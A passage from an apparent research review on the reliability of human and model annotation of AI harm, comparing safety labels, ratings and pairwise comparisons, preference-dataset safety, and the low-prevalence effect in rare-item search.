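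This doesn't prove that comparison is a worse way to judge harm, because the comparisons were harder. Ji and colleagues required annotators to rank every harmless answer above every harmful one, so annotators only had to decide the order when both answers were harmless or both were harmful. Two harmless answers may not differ in harm, but the annotator still has to put one first. The 60.9% therefore partly reflects how many close pairs the dataset contains.

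Even so, the figure is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use comparisons to rank the outputs at the top of a rating scale, because these crowdworkers had trouble agreeing when the safety label did not determine the order.

Using language models instead of crowdworkers would not have eliminated the disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared pairs of language models as annotators of BeaverTails and found conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the items, a range that includes the crowdworkers' rate of about 18%.

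### Experts with a numerical scale

In *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 model replies from 0 to 100 for how usable the hazardous content was, without knowing which model had written each reply. Their intraclass correlation was 0.85, meaning that roughly 85% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies rather than differences between the experts. When the same experts gave verdicts instead of scores, their kappa was 0.68, close to that of Mishra's two annotators. However, the experts judged harder material, and 50 replies is a small sample.

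One expert gave an average score of 36, while the other two averaged 44 and 46. The same expert also gave the lowest scores on a second task, judging how well models had resisted a persistent attacker in 50 conversations. A low score meant less danger in the first task but more danger in the second, so the pattern looks more like a habit of giving low numbers than an opinion about risk.

The experts agreed with one another more closely than with the model that Jin and colleagues used as an automatic judge. The model ranked the replies in a broadly similar order, but its harm scores were 18 points above the experts' average. With a cutoff at 50, the model's scores and the experts' scores would give very different counts of harmful replies.

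| Study | What annotators judged | Annotators | Form | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues | Responses to blatantly dangerous prompts | 3, trained | Safety label | 92% unanimous, kappa 0.83 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Replies to malicious and ordinary prompts | 2 | Safety label | 92.6%, kappa 0.66 |
| Ji and colleagues | Answers to provocative questions | 3.3 per answer on average | Safety label | 81.7% |
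| Ji and colleagues | Answers to the same question | Same workforce | Harmlessness comparison | 60.9% |
| Jin and colleagues | Replies on hazardous chemistry and biology | 3 experts | Score from 0 to 100 | Intraclass correlation 0.85 |
| Jin and colleagues | The same replies | 3 experts | Verdict | Kappa 0.68 |

Written critiques are not in the table because kappa can be calculated for free text only after someone sorts it into categories, and the result then depends partly on how they sorted it.

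### One hundred people, 150 prompts

Three annotators can show that people disagree, but they are too few to show how opinions are distributed. To measure that distribution, Li, Mire and colleagues (*PLURIHARMS*, 2026) had 100 people in the United States each rate the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help with child trafficking. Annotators were told to use their own values and judgment for ratings in between.

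Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts. A language model wrote versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, and 84% of the final selection came from the five middle levels. Annotators disagreed most about prompts from the middle of the range to moderately high harm. One of these prompts asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, a question that could come from a researcher or from someone in danger.

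The annotators rated only the requests and saw no answers. Each person could therefore give many ratings, but the ratings don't measure whether people recognize a dangerous answer when they read one.

### Rating the same request twice

Two people can disagree for many reasons, but it is harder to explain away one person giving different answers to the same question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested for such inconsistency in the ratings that Li and colleagues had collected. No annotator had rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers looked for prompts that meant nearly the same thing.

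The researchers first used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and kept the pairs whose lists were similar enough. This left seven pairs, with 673 cases in which the same annotator had rated both prompts. One researcher then decided that three pairs made the same request in different words. In the other four, one prompt was clearly worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat.

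For the three equivalent pairs, a gap of up to 15 points counted as consistent and a gap of more than 30 as strongly inconsistent. For the other four pairs, a judgment was strongly inconsistent if the annotator rated the milder prompt more than 15 points above the worse one. Strongly inconsistent judgments made up 16.7% of those on the equivalent pairs and 7.9% of those on the others.

| Equivalent pair | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording | Annotators more than 30 points apart |
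|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The second and third pairs have similar shares of inconsistent annotators, but the effects on the averages differ. More than a fifth of the annotators changed their rating of the app request by over 30 points, yet the two averages are almost equal because the changes canceled out. More annotators would solve that problem. For the reactor, the average of 91 people's ratings moved by 15 points, so most of the large changes must have gone in the same direction, which makes the error systematic.

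One annotator gave the first reactor prompt a 100 and the second a 0, though both are requests for ways to increase a reactor's output by manipulating boron, which absorbs neutrons and slows the reaction. The first mentions overriding controls and ignoring alarms, and the second mentions maximizing power while suppressing automatic shutdown, which may sound more like engineering.

A single researcher judged the prompts equivalent, and an engineer might object that a rapid surge and a high steady output are different things. Three pairs are also too few to show how common such shifts are. In a follow-up survey, 15 people rated two reworded pairs. The average rating shifted by a mean of 17.7 points across the two pairs, but only one shift was statistically significant.

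### Dropping the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, but their appendix suggests a smaller effect. They simulated panels of five annotators, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn from the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%), and panels drawn from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to add both counts, although only the first measures the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators.

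That is still a lot, but this analysis did not use the paired prompts. It measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided that by how much they varied across random selections of the same annotator's ratings. A low ratio counted as consistent.

Prompts within a theme differ in harm. An annotator who gives every self-harm prompt a 90 and every privacy prompt a 30 will look perfectly consistent, while one who rates a plea for help differently from a request for methods will look inconsistent. The filter may therefore keep people who react to the topic and remove people who read closely, even though spotting dangerous detail requires close reading.

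The same doubt applies to Ghafouri and colleagues' conclusion that unstable judgment tends to be permissive. They base it on the more consistent half giving ratings about 13 points higher on average, but people who respond to alarming topics might well produce both the higher ratings and the lower ratio.

### Error, values or no opinion

Much annotation practice treats disagreement as error. Vidgen and colleagues used the majority's judgment as the final label, and Zhao and colleagues discarded items on which their language models disagreed too much. There are good reasons for this, since some disagreement is carelessness and a developer training an ordinary safety classifier needs one label per example.

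Li and colleagues object that this throws away legitimate differences in values. They asked annotators about their backgrounds, moral outlook and experience online, and found that people who had encountered more toxic behavior online tended to rate prompts as more harmful. They also found that a language model predicted a person's ratings better when given 100 of that person's own ratings than when given the group's averages, with the typical error falling from about 25 points to 20.

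This evidence is weaker than it looks. Annotators' traits alone explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, and adding combinations of traits raised that to about 7%. A person's past ratings may predict their future ones because they reveal values, but a habit like the low-scoring expert's would also make ratings predictable. According to earlier work cited in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), individual rating behavior and moral values both predict safety labels better than demographic groups do. So a lack of demographic patterns doesn't show that disagreement is just noise.

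Experts can disagree on principle too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes the disagreement it documents in safety tests of mental health AI to differences in the experts' professional frameworks and norms.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that both sides wrongly assume that every annotator has an opinion to record. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in the 1960s that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later survey researchers explained such answers as attempts to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. In one dataset of chatbot ratings, one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

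The researchers examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 reflected no real opinion and 14 reflected an opinion made up on the spot from whatever seemed important. But they had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the numbers don't show how common such answers are. Many of the exchanges were also greetings or simple factual questions, and people may have firmer views about dangerous subjects such as bombs.

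A set of labels rarely shows why annotators disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hateful and offensive posts, argues that averaging presents a value judgment as if it were a fact. It also concedes that with three annotators per post, a two-to-one split could come from different thresholds or from one annotator misreading the post. Repeating items would expose some of the misreadings and empty answers, but not an annotator who always understands "harmful" in an unusual way, because that person's answers would be consistent.

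### When the question has an answer

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) proposes using the type of task to decide whether disagreement between annotators is noise or information. If annotators count how often a name occurs in a document, there is one right answer, so disagreement is noise. If they identify sexist language, they have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, so disagreement carries information. Tasks such as labeling an ambiguous image fall in between, because clear guidelines help but some reasonable disagreement remains.

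The question of whether instructions for making a toxin would work does not fit neatly anywhere on this scale. It has one right answer, like the count of names, but annotators cannot find that answer in the text alone. Disagreement therefore still reflects error, but the usual remedy of a majority vote is unsuitable because two laypeople can outvote a chemist who is the only one who knows the answer.

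Some annotators may also have no opinion about whether an item is harmful. A layperson who must choose between "safe" and "unsafe" will guess, and the dataset will record that guess in the same form as a chemist's judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. For technical questions about danger, that option would at least show which items need a specialist.

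Annotators' values affect how they answer "Is this reply unsafe?" because it combines several questions. People can agree that a recipe has a 5% chance of working and still disagree about whether that is too high, whether it matters that the recipe is in textbooks, and how much inconvenience to honest chemists is acceptable. One yes-or-no label covers all of this, so a developer can't tell from a low kappa whether to hire better experts or write a clearer policy.

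*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), tested whether AI helps people without expertise to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Technical experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each step in a plan and estimated the step's probability of success from 0 to 100%. Other experts estimated the chance that the authorities would stop the plot. The researchers kept these estimates separate from the question of how much help is too much, which they addressed in the study's criteria. Experts who disagree about a step's chance of success are therefore disagreeing about a fact. But nobody will carry out the plan to find out who is right, so the study still has to rely on the panel's judgment.

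### Annotators who are wrong together

Researchers can increase agreement among annotators without improving their judgments. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project at the University of California, Los Angeles that sorted television programs by violence. The researchers focused on getting their annotators to agree, and succeeded, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The annotators applied the rules consistently, but few viewers would have thought the results measured violence. Detailed safety guidelines carry the same risk, especially if they define danger by easily spotted features, such as alarming words.

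Judging annotators by their agreement with each other can even penalize the one who is right. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 replies are dangerous, but only a chemist can recognize 50 of those. Two laypeople each flag the other 150 and nothing else, so their kappa is 1 even though both missed a quarter of the dangerous replies. A chemist who flags exactly the 200 dangerous replies has a kappa of 0.83 with each layperson. If the developer then drops the annotator who agrees least with the others, it will drop the chemist.

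## Experiments that compare forms of judgment on the same material

The BeaverTails results could not show which form of judgment works better, because the comparison task was also harder. To find out, researchers keep the material the same and change only what they ask annotators to record. Most of the material in these experiments is harmless, such as translations, legal documents, paintings and ordinary chatbot answers.

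### Translations, scored and compared

The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they score one. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, say that this common assumption proved false for machine translation. They cite a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 for ratings on a five-point scale and 0.39 for choices between two translations. Alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It works for any number of annotators and can treat a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5.

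The figures come from an earlier experiment in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018). Two systems translated TED talk sentences from German into English, and the researchers picked 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen university students fluent in both languages rated the translations one at a time, from "very bad" to "very good". Fourteen students saw them in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". Some items came up twice to show how consistent each student was.

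| Treatment of the data | Alpha, ratings | Alpha, comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Each student's ratings standardized | 0.28 | Not applicable |
| Most disputed items removed | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Least consistent students removed | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Before any adjustment, ratings and comparisons were equally unreliable. Standardizing the ratings to remove each student's harshness or leniency made them slightly more reliable, and the lower two rows also use standardized ratings. When the researchers removed the items on which verdicts varied most, keeping at least 70% of all items, comparisons became slightly more reliable than ratings. When they separately removed students who often contradicted themselves on repeated items, ratings became much more reliable than comparisons.

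The figures of 0.51 and 0.39 therefore come from 8 of the 16 students who gave ratings and 5 of the 14 who made comparisons, and the cutoff was stricter for the comparisons. Among all the students, those who made comparisons were somewhat more consistent with themselves than those who gave ratings (0.51 against 0.40), though the difference could easily be chance. They also found their task slightly easier. It seems fairer to say that comparing had no clear advantage here than that Thurstone was wrong. The 2018 paper calls the two forms of judgment comparable.

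With dangerous items, either filter could discard correct verdicts along with careless ones.

Ratings had a clearer advantage in training. Kreutzer and colleagues trained reward models on each form of judgment and compared their scores with an automatic measure of how much editing each translation needed. The correlation was 0.22 with ratings and 0.13 with comparisons. The gap was at least as large (0.26 against 0.13) when a program supplied the feedback instead of the students, so human inconsistency does not explain it. A rating probably carries more information than a choice. Both forms improved the final translation system, raising its score on a standard measure of overlap with human translations from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons.

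### Lawyers and painting experts

Agreement among judges does not show that they are right, so *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used documents whose order of quality was set in advance. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, which the researchers controlled through the prompts. Practicing lawyers scored some documents against a rubric, a list of criteria that awards points for required elements and deducts them for faults such as invented facts. They also compared documents in pairs and chose the better one. The lawyers made about 1,500 judgments of each kind.

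The rankings from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the rankings from the rubric. Comparing also took less than half the time. The gap was much smaller for single judgments. One lawyer's comparison favored the document intended to be better about 67% of the time, and the rubric scores did so about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The accurate rankings came from combining many comparisons.

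This is strong evidence that comparisons work better than checklists, but weaker evidence that they work better than ratings in general. A rubric adds up many small verdicts, and the weaker documents may have been worse in ways the criteria did not cover. Safety guidelines that list forbidden features could miss unforeseen dangers in the same way.

Ratings did better in a study of paintings but still came second to comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings for qualities such as composition and brush technique, by both rating and comparing them. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the experts produced the same ranking, comparisons scored 0.80 and ratings 0.70. Each expert made 612 comparisons but only 50 ratings for each quality, which favors comparisons, although the researchers report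 that the advantage remained when they equalized the numbers. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also reports that comparing image captions was faster and more consistent than rating them.

The painting researchers still needed the ratings. Comparisons put the paintings in order but could not place them on the five-point scale, because comparisons have no zero point. The researchers used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed reference points. This reduced the average gap between the results of two methods of turning comparisons into scores from 0.28 points to 0.16.

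The same design might work for rating harm if a panel could agree on how severe a few reference replies are, but any error in a reference would shift every score that depended on it.

### When the two forms contradict each other

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons measure the same thing, in which case the higher-rated answer would also win the comparison. They used 500 pairs of answers from an early chatbot called Alpaca. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the answers from 1 to 7, considering accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Thirteen others compared the answers in each pair and could call them equal. When the researchers combined three workers' verdicts on each item, ratings and comparisons gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs.

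Most of these disagreements were mild, since in about 45% of the pairs one form produced a winner and the other a tie. The two forms picked opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs. But both picked a winner in only 41.5%, and within that group they contradicted each other about a third of the time, compared with half the time if the winners had been chosen by coin toss.

No worker used both forms of judgment, so part of the conflict was ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth worker's comparisons matched the majority of the other three only 63% of the time, with half credit for near misses that involved a tie. But disagreement between people cannot account for all of the conflict, because the language model GPT-3.5 gave both kinds of verdict on 42,000 pairs and was inconsistent on 58% of them, again mostly because of ties.

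The inconsistent pairs tended to be close in quality. Comparing also seems to make people look at how two answers differ, while rating makes them look at how well one answer does the task. In one example, workers who compared two answers preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while workers who rated them marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. If two replies contain the same dangerous step, people comparing them will choose on some other basis.

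The form of judgment also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. They then measured the win rate, which is how often people preferred the selected answers to those of a rival model. When people judged by comparing, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the comparison-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the ratings-trained model by 5.0. A developer who trains and tests with the same form of judgment may therefore overestimate the improvement.

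### Irrelevant features

Comparisons reveal small differences well, which is a drawback when the differences are irrelevant. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four language models as judges and no people. They took pairs of chatbot answers and told another model to make the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. The rewriting reversed about 35% of the judges' verdicts when they compared the answers directly, but only about 9% when they scored each answer separately.

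In another test, the judges had to check only whether answers followed the formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair followed all of them. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs when they scored them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when they compared them, although the prompt allowed ties. Tripathi and colleagues then made one answer sound more assertive but break one or more of the three instructions. Comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the answer broke only one or two, while scores remained about as accurate as before.

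Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers, 50 times by scoring the answers and 50 times by choosing the better one. The average scores of the two answers were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart on a ten-point scale, yet the models still picked winners. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair went against its own majority. One of the models also favored the answer shown first in 21 of the 29 pairs, a bias that more votes would not remove. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences. That may be true, but the scores averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left them little room to differ.

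These results seem to conflict with those from the legal documents, where both lawyers and model judges were more accurate when they made comparisons. The difference in material probably explains the conflict. Sensitivity to differences helped with the legal documents because they differed in the quality that judges were supposed to assess, but it hurt accuracy when Tripathi and colleagues added differences that judges were supposed to ignore.

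It is not yet known whether people are as easily swayed when they compare dangerous replies, and experiments with model judges cannot settle this. If they are, annotators could judge a recipe with stern warnings and a professional tone "safer" than a blunter version that works equally well. Rating each reply separately would at least let annotators give both the highest harm score.

### Six kinds of feedback in a simulation

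In the simulated driving and robot tasks of Metz and colleagues, a program stood in for annotators and used the true reward for every action to compute a perfect judge's answers. It judged short recordings, up to 50 steps long, of agents with different levels of skill. A rating from 1 to 10 reflected the total reward in a recording, and a comparison showed which of two recordings had the higher total. Demonstrations came from an expert agent performing the task, and corrections came from the expert starting at the same point as a weaker agent and doing better. The other two forms were descriptions and choices between two descriptions.

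The researchers trained a reward model on each form of judgment, then trained a new agent on that model's scores. To imitate human error, they added random noise to the rewards that determined the verdicts. This moved ratings up or down the scale and reversed some comparisons, mainly between recordings of similar quality. For demonstrations, they disturbed the expert's actions and the situations it encountered.

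As the noise increased, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons matched the true reward much less closely. The match declined less for models trained on descriptions. Models trained on demonstrations matched the true reward less well to begin with, but noise affected them less. Moderate noise in corrections sometimes improved the final agent, perhaps because it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences.

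How closely a learned reward matched the true reward did not always predict how well the agent performed. A simulated four-legged robot did worse than expected with rewards that matched closely. A simulated humanoid moved almost as well as the expert, even though the rewards it trained on matched the true ones rather poorly. So a developer cannot choose a form of judgment only by checking how accurately the reward model reproduces the verdicts.

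The simulation shows how much a given amount of error harms learning from each form, but not how much error people make in each, because the researchers chose the amount and made it comparable for all six. They call for studies with people to find realistic amounts. The program also skipped comparisons between recordings with nearly equal rewards, although the translation students had found similar items hardest to compare.

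The simulated errors were also random rather than systematic. Descriptions might lose their advantage if their writer misunderstood a whole group of situations, because one wrong description would then make the reward model score all of them incorrectly.

### Safer is not safe

A comparison ranks two replies without showing whether either is safe, so the preferred reply can be dangerous and the rejected reply can be safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify both replies in each pair as safe or unsafe in two public datasets that developers widely use for safety training. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred reply was unsafe in 82.2% of 43,452 pairs. In HH-RLHF, the rejected reply was safe in 87.2% of 49,388 pairs, all from single-exchange conversations.

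Both percentages are shares of all the pairs that the model screened. Kumar and colleagues also report that 2.1% of the rejected replies in PKU-SafeRLHF were safe and that 6.6% of the preferred replies in HH-RLHF were unsafe. They also give the number of pairs with a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one. The other figures in this table come from subtraction and are accurate to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

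| GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply safe, rejected reply unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Preferred reply unsafe, rejected reply safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

In more than four-fifths of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, both replies are unsafe. The annotators may well have been right about which reply was safer, but it would be a mistake to treat the one they chose as safe. Kumar and colleagues call the dataset's safety labels "effectively inverted", but only about 0.3% of the pairs have an unsafe reply preferred to a safe one.

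Most HH-RLHF pairs contain two safe replies. Kumar and colleagues say that the rejected reply in this dataset is the less helpful one, not the less safe. In one pair, the user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The preferred reply agrees to help but does not give the address, and the rejected reply refuses.

In a separate check on 200 replies to test prompts, GPT-4o-mini matched human annotators 93% of the time. A 7% error rate could not raise a low figure to 82%, but it could account for all of the apparently inverted pairs.

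What a model learns from such pairs depends on how the developer uses them. Kumar and colleagues use direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, it minimizes

−log σ(β · [log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋))])

where y₊ is the preferred reply and y₋ the rejected one, π is the probability that the chatbot gives a reply, π₀ is the probability that a fixed reference model gives it, σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, and β controls how strongly training holds the chatbot to the reference model.

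Suppose both replies help with a crime, and the chatbot initially gives each of them 20% of the time and refuses the other 60%. After training, it might give the milder reply 30% of the time and the worse one 5%, and refuse 65% of the time. Or it might give the milder reply 60% of the time and the worse one 10%, and refuse 30% of the time. The milder reply is six times as likely as the worse one in both cases, so the formula gives the same result, even though the chatbot helps with the crime 35% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second. The chatbot learns from the pair which kind of help to prefer, but the pair contains no refusal for it to learn from.

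Pairs of safe replies teach a chatbot nothing about danger, and pairs like the one about the senator's address can teach it that agreeing is better than refusing. The consequences could be worse for a safety classifier. If a developer used every preferred reply in PKU-SafeRLHF as an example of safe behavior, about 35,700 of the 43,452 examples would be unsafe. A developer can avoid this by using the dataset's separate safety labels. Kumar and colleagues ran their training experiments on cleaned data and did not measure how much harm the original pairs do.

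### From translations to severe harm

Some of these results also apply to severe harm because they follow from the form of judgment. For example, the DPO formula is the same whether a pair contains two clumsy translations or two sets of weapon instructions. The error rates are less likely to apply, because few annotators can check a laboratory protocol. In these experiments, the students were fluent in both languages and could tell whether a translation was wrong, and the lawyers knew the law.

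The experiments also used far more balanced material than a search for rare dangers would. Each legal task came with documents at all three quality levels, and the translation researchers deliberately chose pairs that differed in quality. Nobody had to find one bad item among thousands of good ones, and missing a bad item counted as no worse than a false alarm.

Agreement on harm can be much higher than agreement on translations. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports an alpha of about 0.8 for ratings of how harmful chatbot replies were, compared with 0.23 for the unadjusted translation ratings. This gap is far larger than any difference between ratings and comparisons in the translation experiment. But even when overall agreement is high, raters can disagree at the severe end of the scale, where agreement matters most. Disagreement there exceeded 20% for one chatbot, Pixtral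 12B.

Newer chatbots may also be harder to judge. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), annotators gave more varied harm ratings to replies from GPT-5 and the Claude Sonnet models than to replies from the older GPT-4o, whose harmfulness was easier to interpret. Annotators may therefore be less reliable on new models than tests on older models suggest.

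## Experiments on rare positives

An annotator who checks AI outputs for severe harm may read hundreds of harmless ones before a dangerous one appears. Psychologists have studied the effects of such long runs, mostly with pictures. When a target is rare, people lean toward answering "no" and miss a larger share of the targets that do appear. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

### People miss more of what they seldom see

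The best-known demonstration is *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in 2005. Volunteers looked for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Experts with strong reason to be careful also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so the prevalence of cancer hardly changed. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases were cancers. The miss rate was 30% in daily work and 12% for the same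 cancers in the session. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in airport screeners and in drivers watching for road hazards.

How often people find a target seems to depend on how common that kind of target is, as well as on how common targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They also had less practice with the rarest items, so expectation may not be the only cause. If the pattern holds for text, an annotator who flags insults and scams all day could still miss something rarer, such as a working toxin recipe.

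In both experiments reported in *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, people missed rare targets more often than common ones, whether or not the targets were threatening.

### A stricter standard and a shorter search

Signal detection theory separates two possible causes of missed targets. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before answering "yes". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished.

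*False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* suggests that people become stricter because they try to make about as many misses as false alarms. Suppose an annotator with no leaning either way would catch 84% of unsafe replies and wrongly flag 16% of safe ones. The annotator reads 1,000 replies, of which 10 are unsafe. The table uses the standard model of signal detection to show what happens if the annotator changes only the criterion.

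| Annotator's aim | Unsafe replies missed, of 10 | Safe replies flagged, of 990 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaning | 1.6 | 157 | 84% |
| As many misses as false alarms | 6.8 | 6.8 | 98.6% |
| Fewest errors in total | 9.0 | 0.5 | 99.0% |
| Least damage, if a miss is 5,000 times as bad | 0.02 | 823 | 18% |

An annotator who shifts toward "no" is therefore not necessarily being careless, since the shift makes the annotator more accurate. A developer who pays or ranks annotators by accuracy is rewarding them for missing nine out of ten unsafe replies. The last row shows that avoiding misses at this level of skill requires flagging five-sixths of the safe replies.

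People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory in which searchers have a second threshold that sets how long they look before giving up. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on attention. The study tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for common or rare targets. Some misses may also be slips, where a person who has pressed "no" many times in a row presses it again too quickly. All of these explanations could be partly right. Quitting early probably matters more for an agent's log of thousands of lines than for a short reply, since a reader who stops halfway may never reach the decisive line.

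AI reviewers can save effort in a similar way. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI drafts against company financial statements. It was instructed to count each line it looked up as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. The model checked more when the stated error rate was higher. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup per draft and all of them with nine.

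### Feedback can create the effect

In most of the classic experiments, people learned after each answer whether they were right. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested whether this feedback matters. Participants looked at pictures of white blood cells and judged whether each was a blast, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukemia. Partway through, the prevalence of blasts fell from 50% to 20%, though nobody had told the participants what to expect. With feedback, 25 novices and 21 medical professionals became stricter, as groups, about calling a cell a blast, the professionals less so. Without feedback, neither group's strictness changed significantly.

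Someone who keeps answering "no" and keeps hearing "correct" learns that blasts are rare. Without feedback, the same run of "no" answers could also mean that the person is overlooking blasts. Other ways of learning the base rate have the same effect. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people became stricter just because the researchers told them the prevalence. The effect can also continue after feedback stops. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people who had worked through a low-prevalence batch with feedback tended to be stricter on the next batch.

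Without feedback, rarity can make people apply a category more broadly. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to approve or reject 240 proposals for scientific studies. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some participants, who then rejected more of the ethically ambiguous ones. In a simpler experiment, people began to call purple dots blue as blue dots became rarer, and neither a warning nor payment for staying consistent prevented the shift.

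The ethics task may be closer to safety annotation than the tool search was, because people read text and applied a concept with unclear boundaries. An annotator who gets no feedback and rarely sees a seriously dangerous request might start flagging mild ones. That could increase false alarms without helping annotators recognize a subtle weapon recipe, since participants in the ethics task had expanded their concept to cases they could already see were doubtful.

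### When most people miss, voting makes it worse

If rarity biases all annotators in the same direction, adding more annotators may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) first examines this in data from two earlier laboratory experiments, in which 96 students classified blood cells. The students knew the share of blasts in each batch but got no feedback during the main task. In batches with 10% blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts.

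Let *p* be the chance that one person catches a given blast. A majority of three catches it if all three people do, or if exactly two do, which happens with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Subtracting *p* gives the improvement of a majority of three over one person, *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is between 0 and 0.5. At these students' average *p* of 0.489, a majority of three would catch 48.4% of the blasts and a majority of seven 47.6%. The loss is small because *p* is close to 0.5, but it grows quickly for harder items.

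| Chance that one person catches it | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 97% |
| 48.9% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| 30% | 22% | 13% |
| 10% | 3% | 0.3% |

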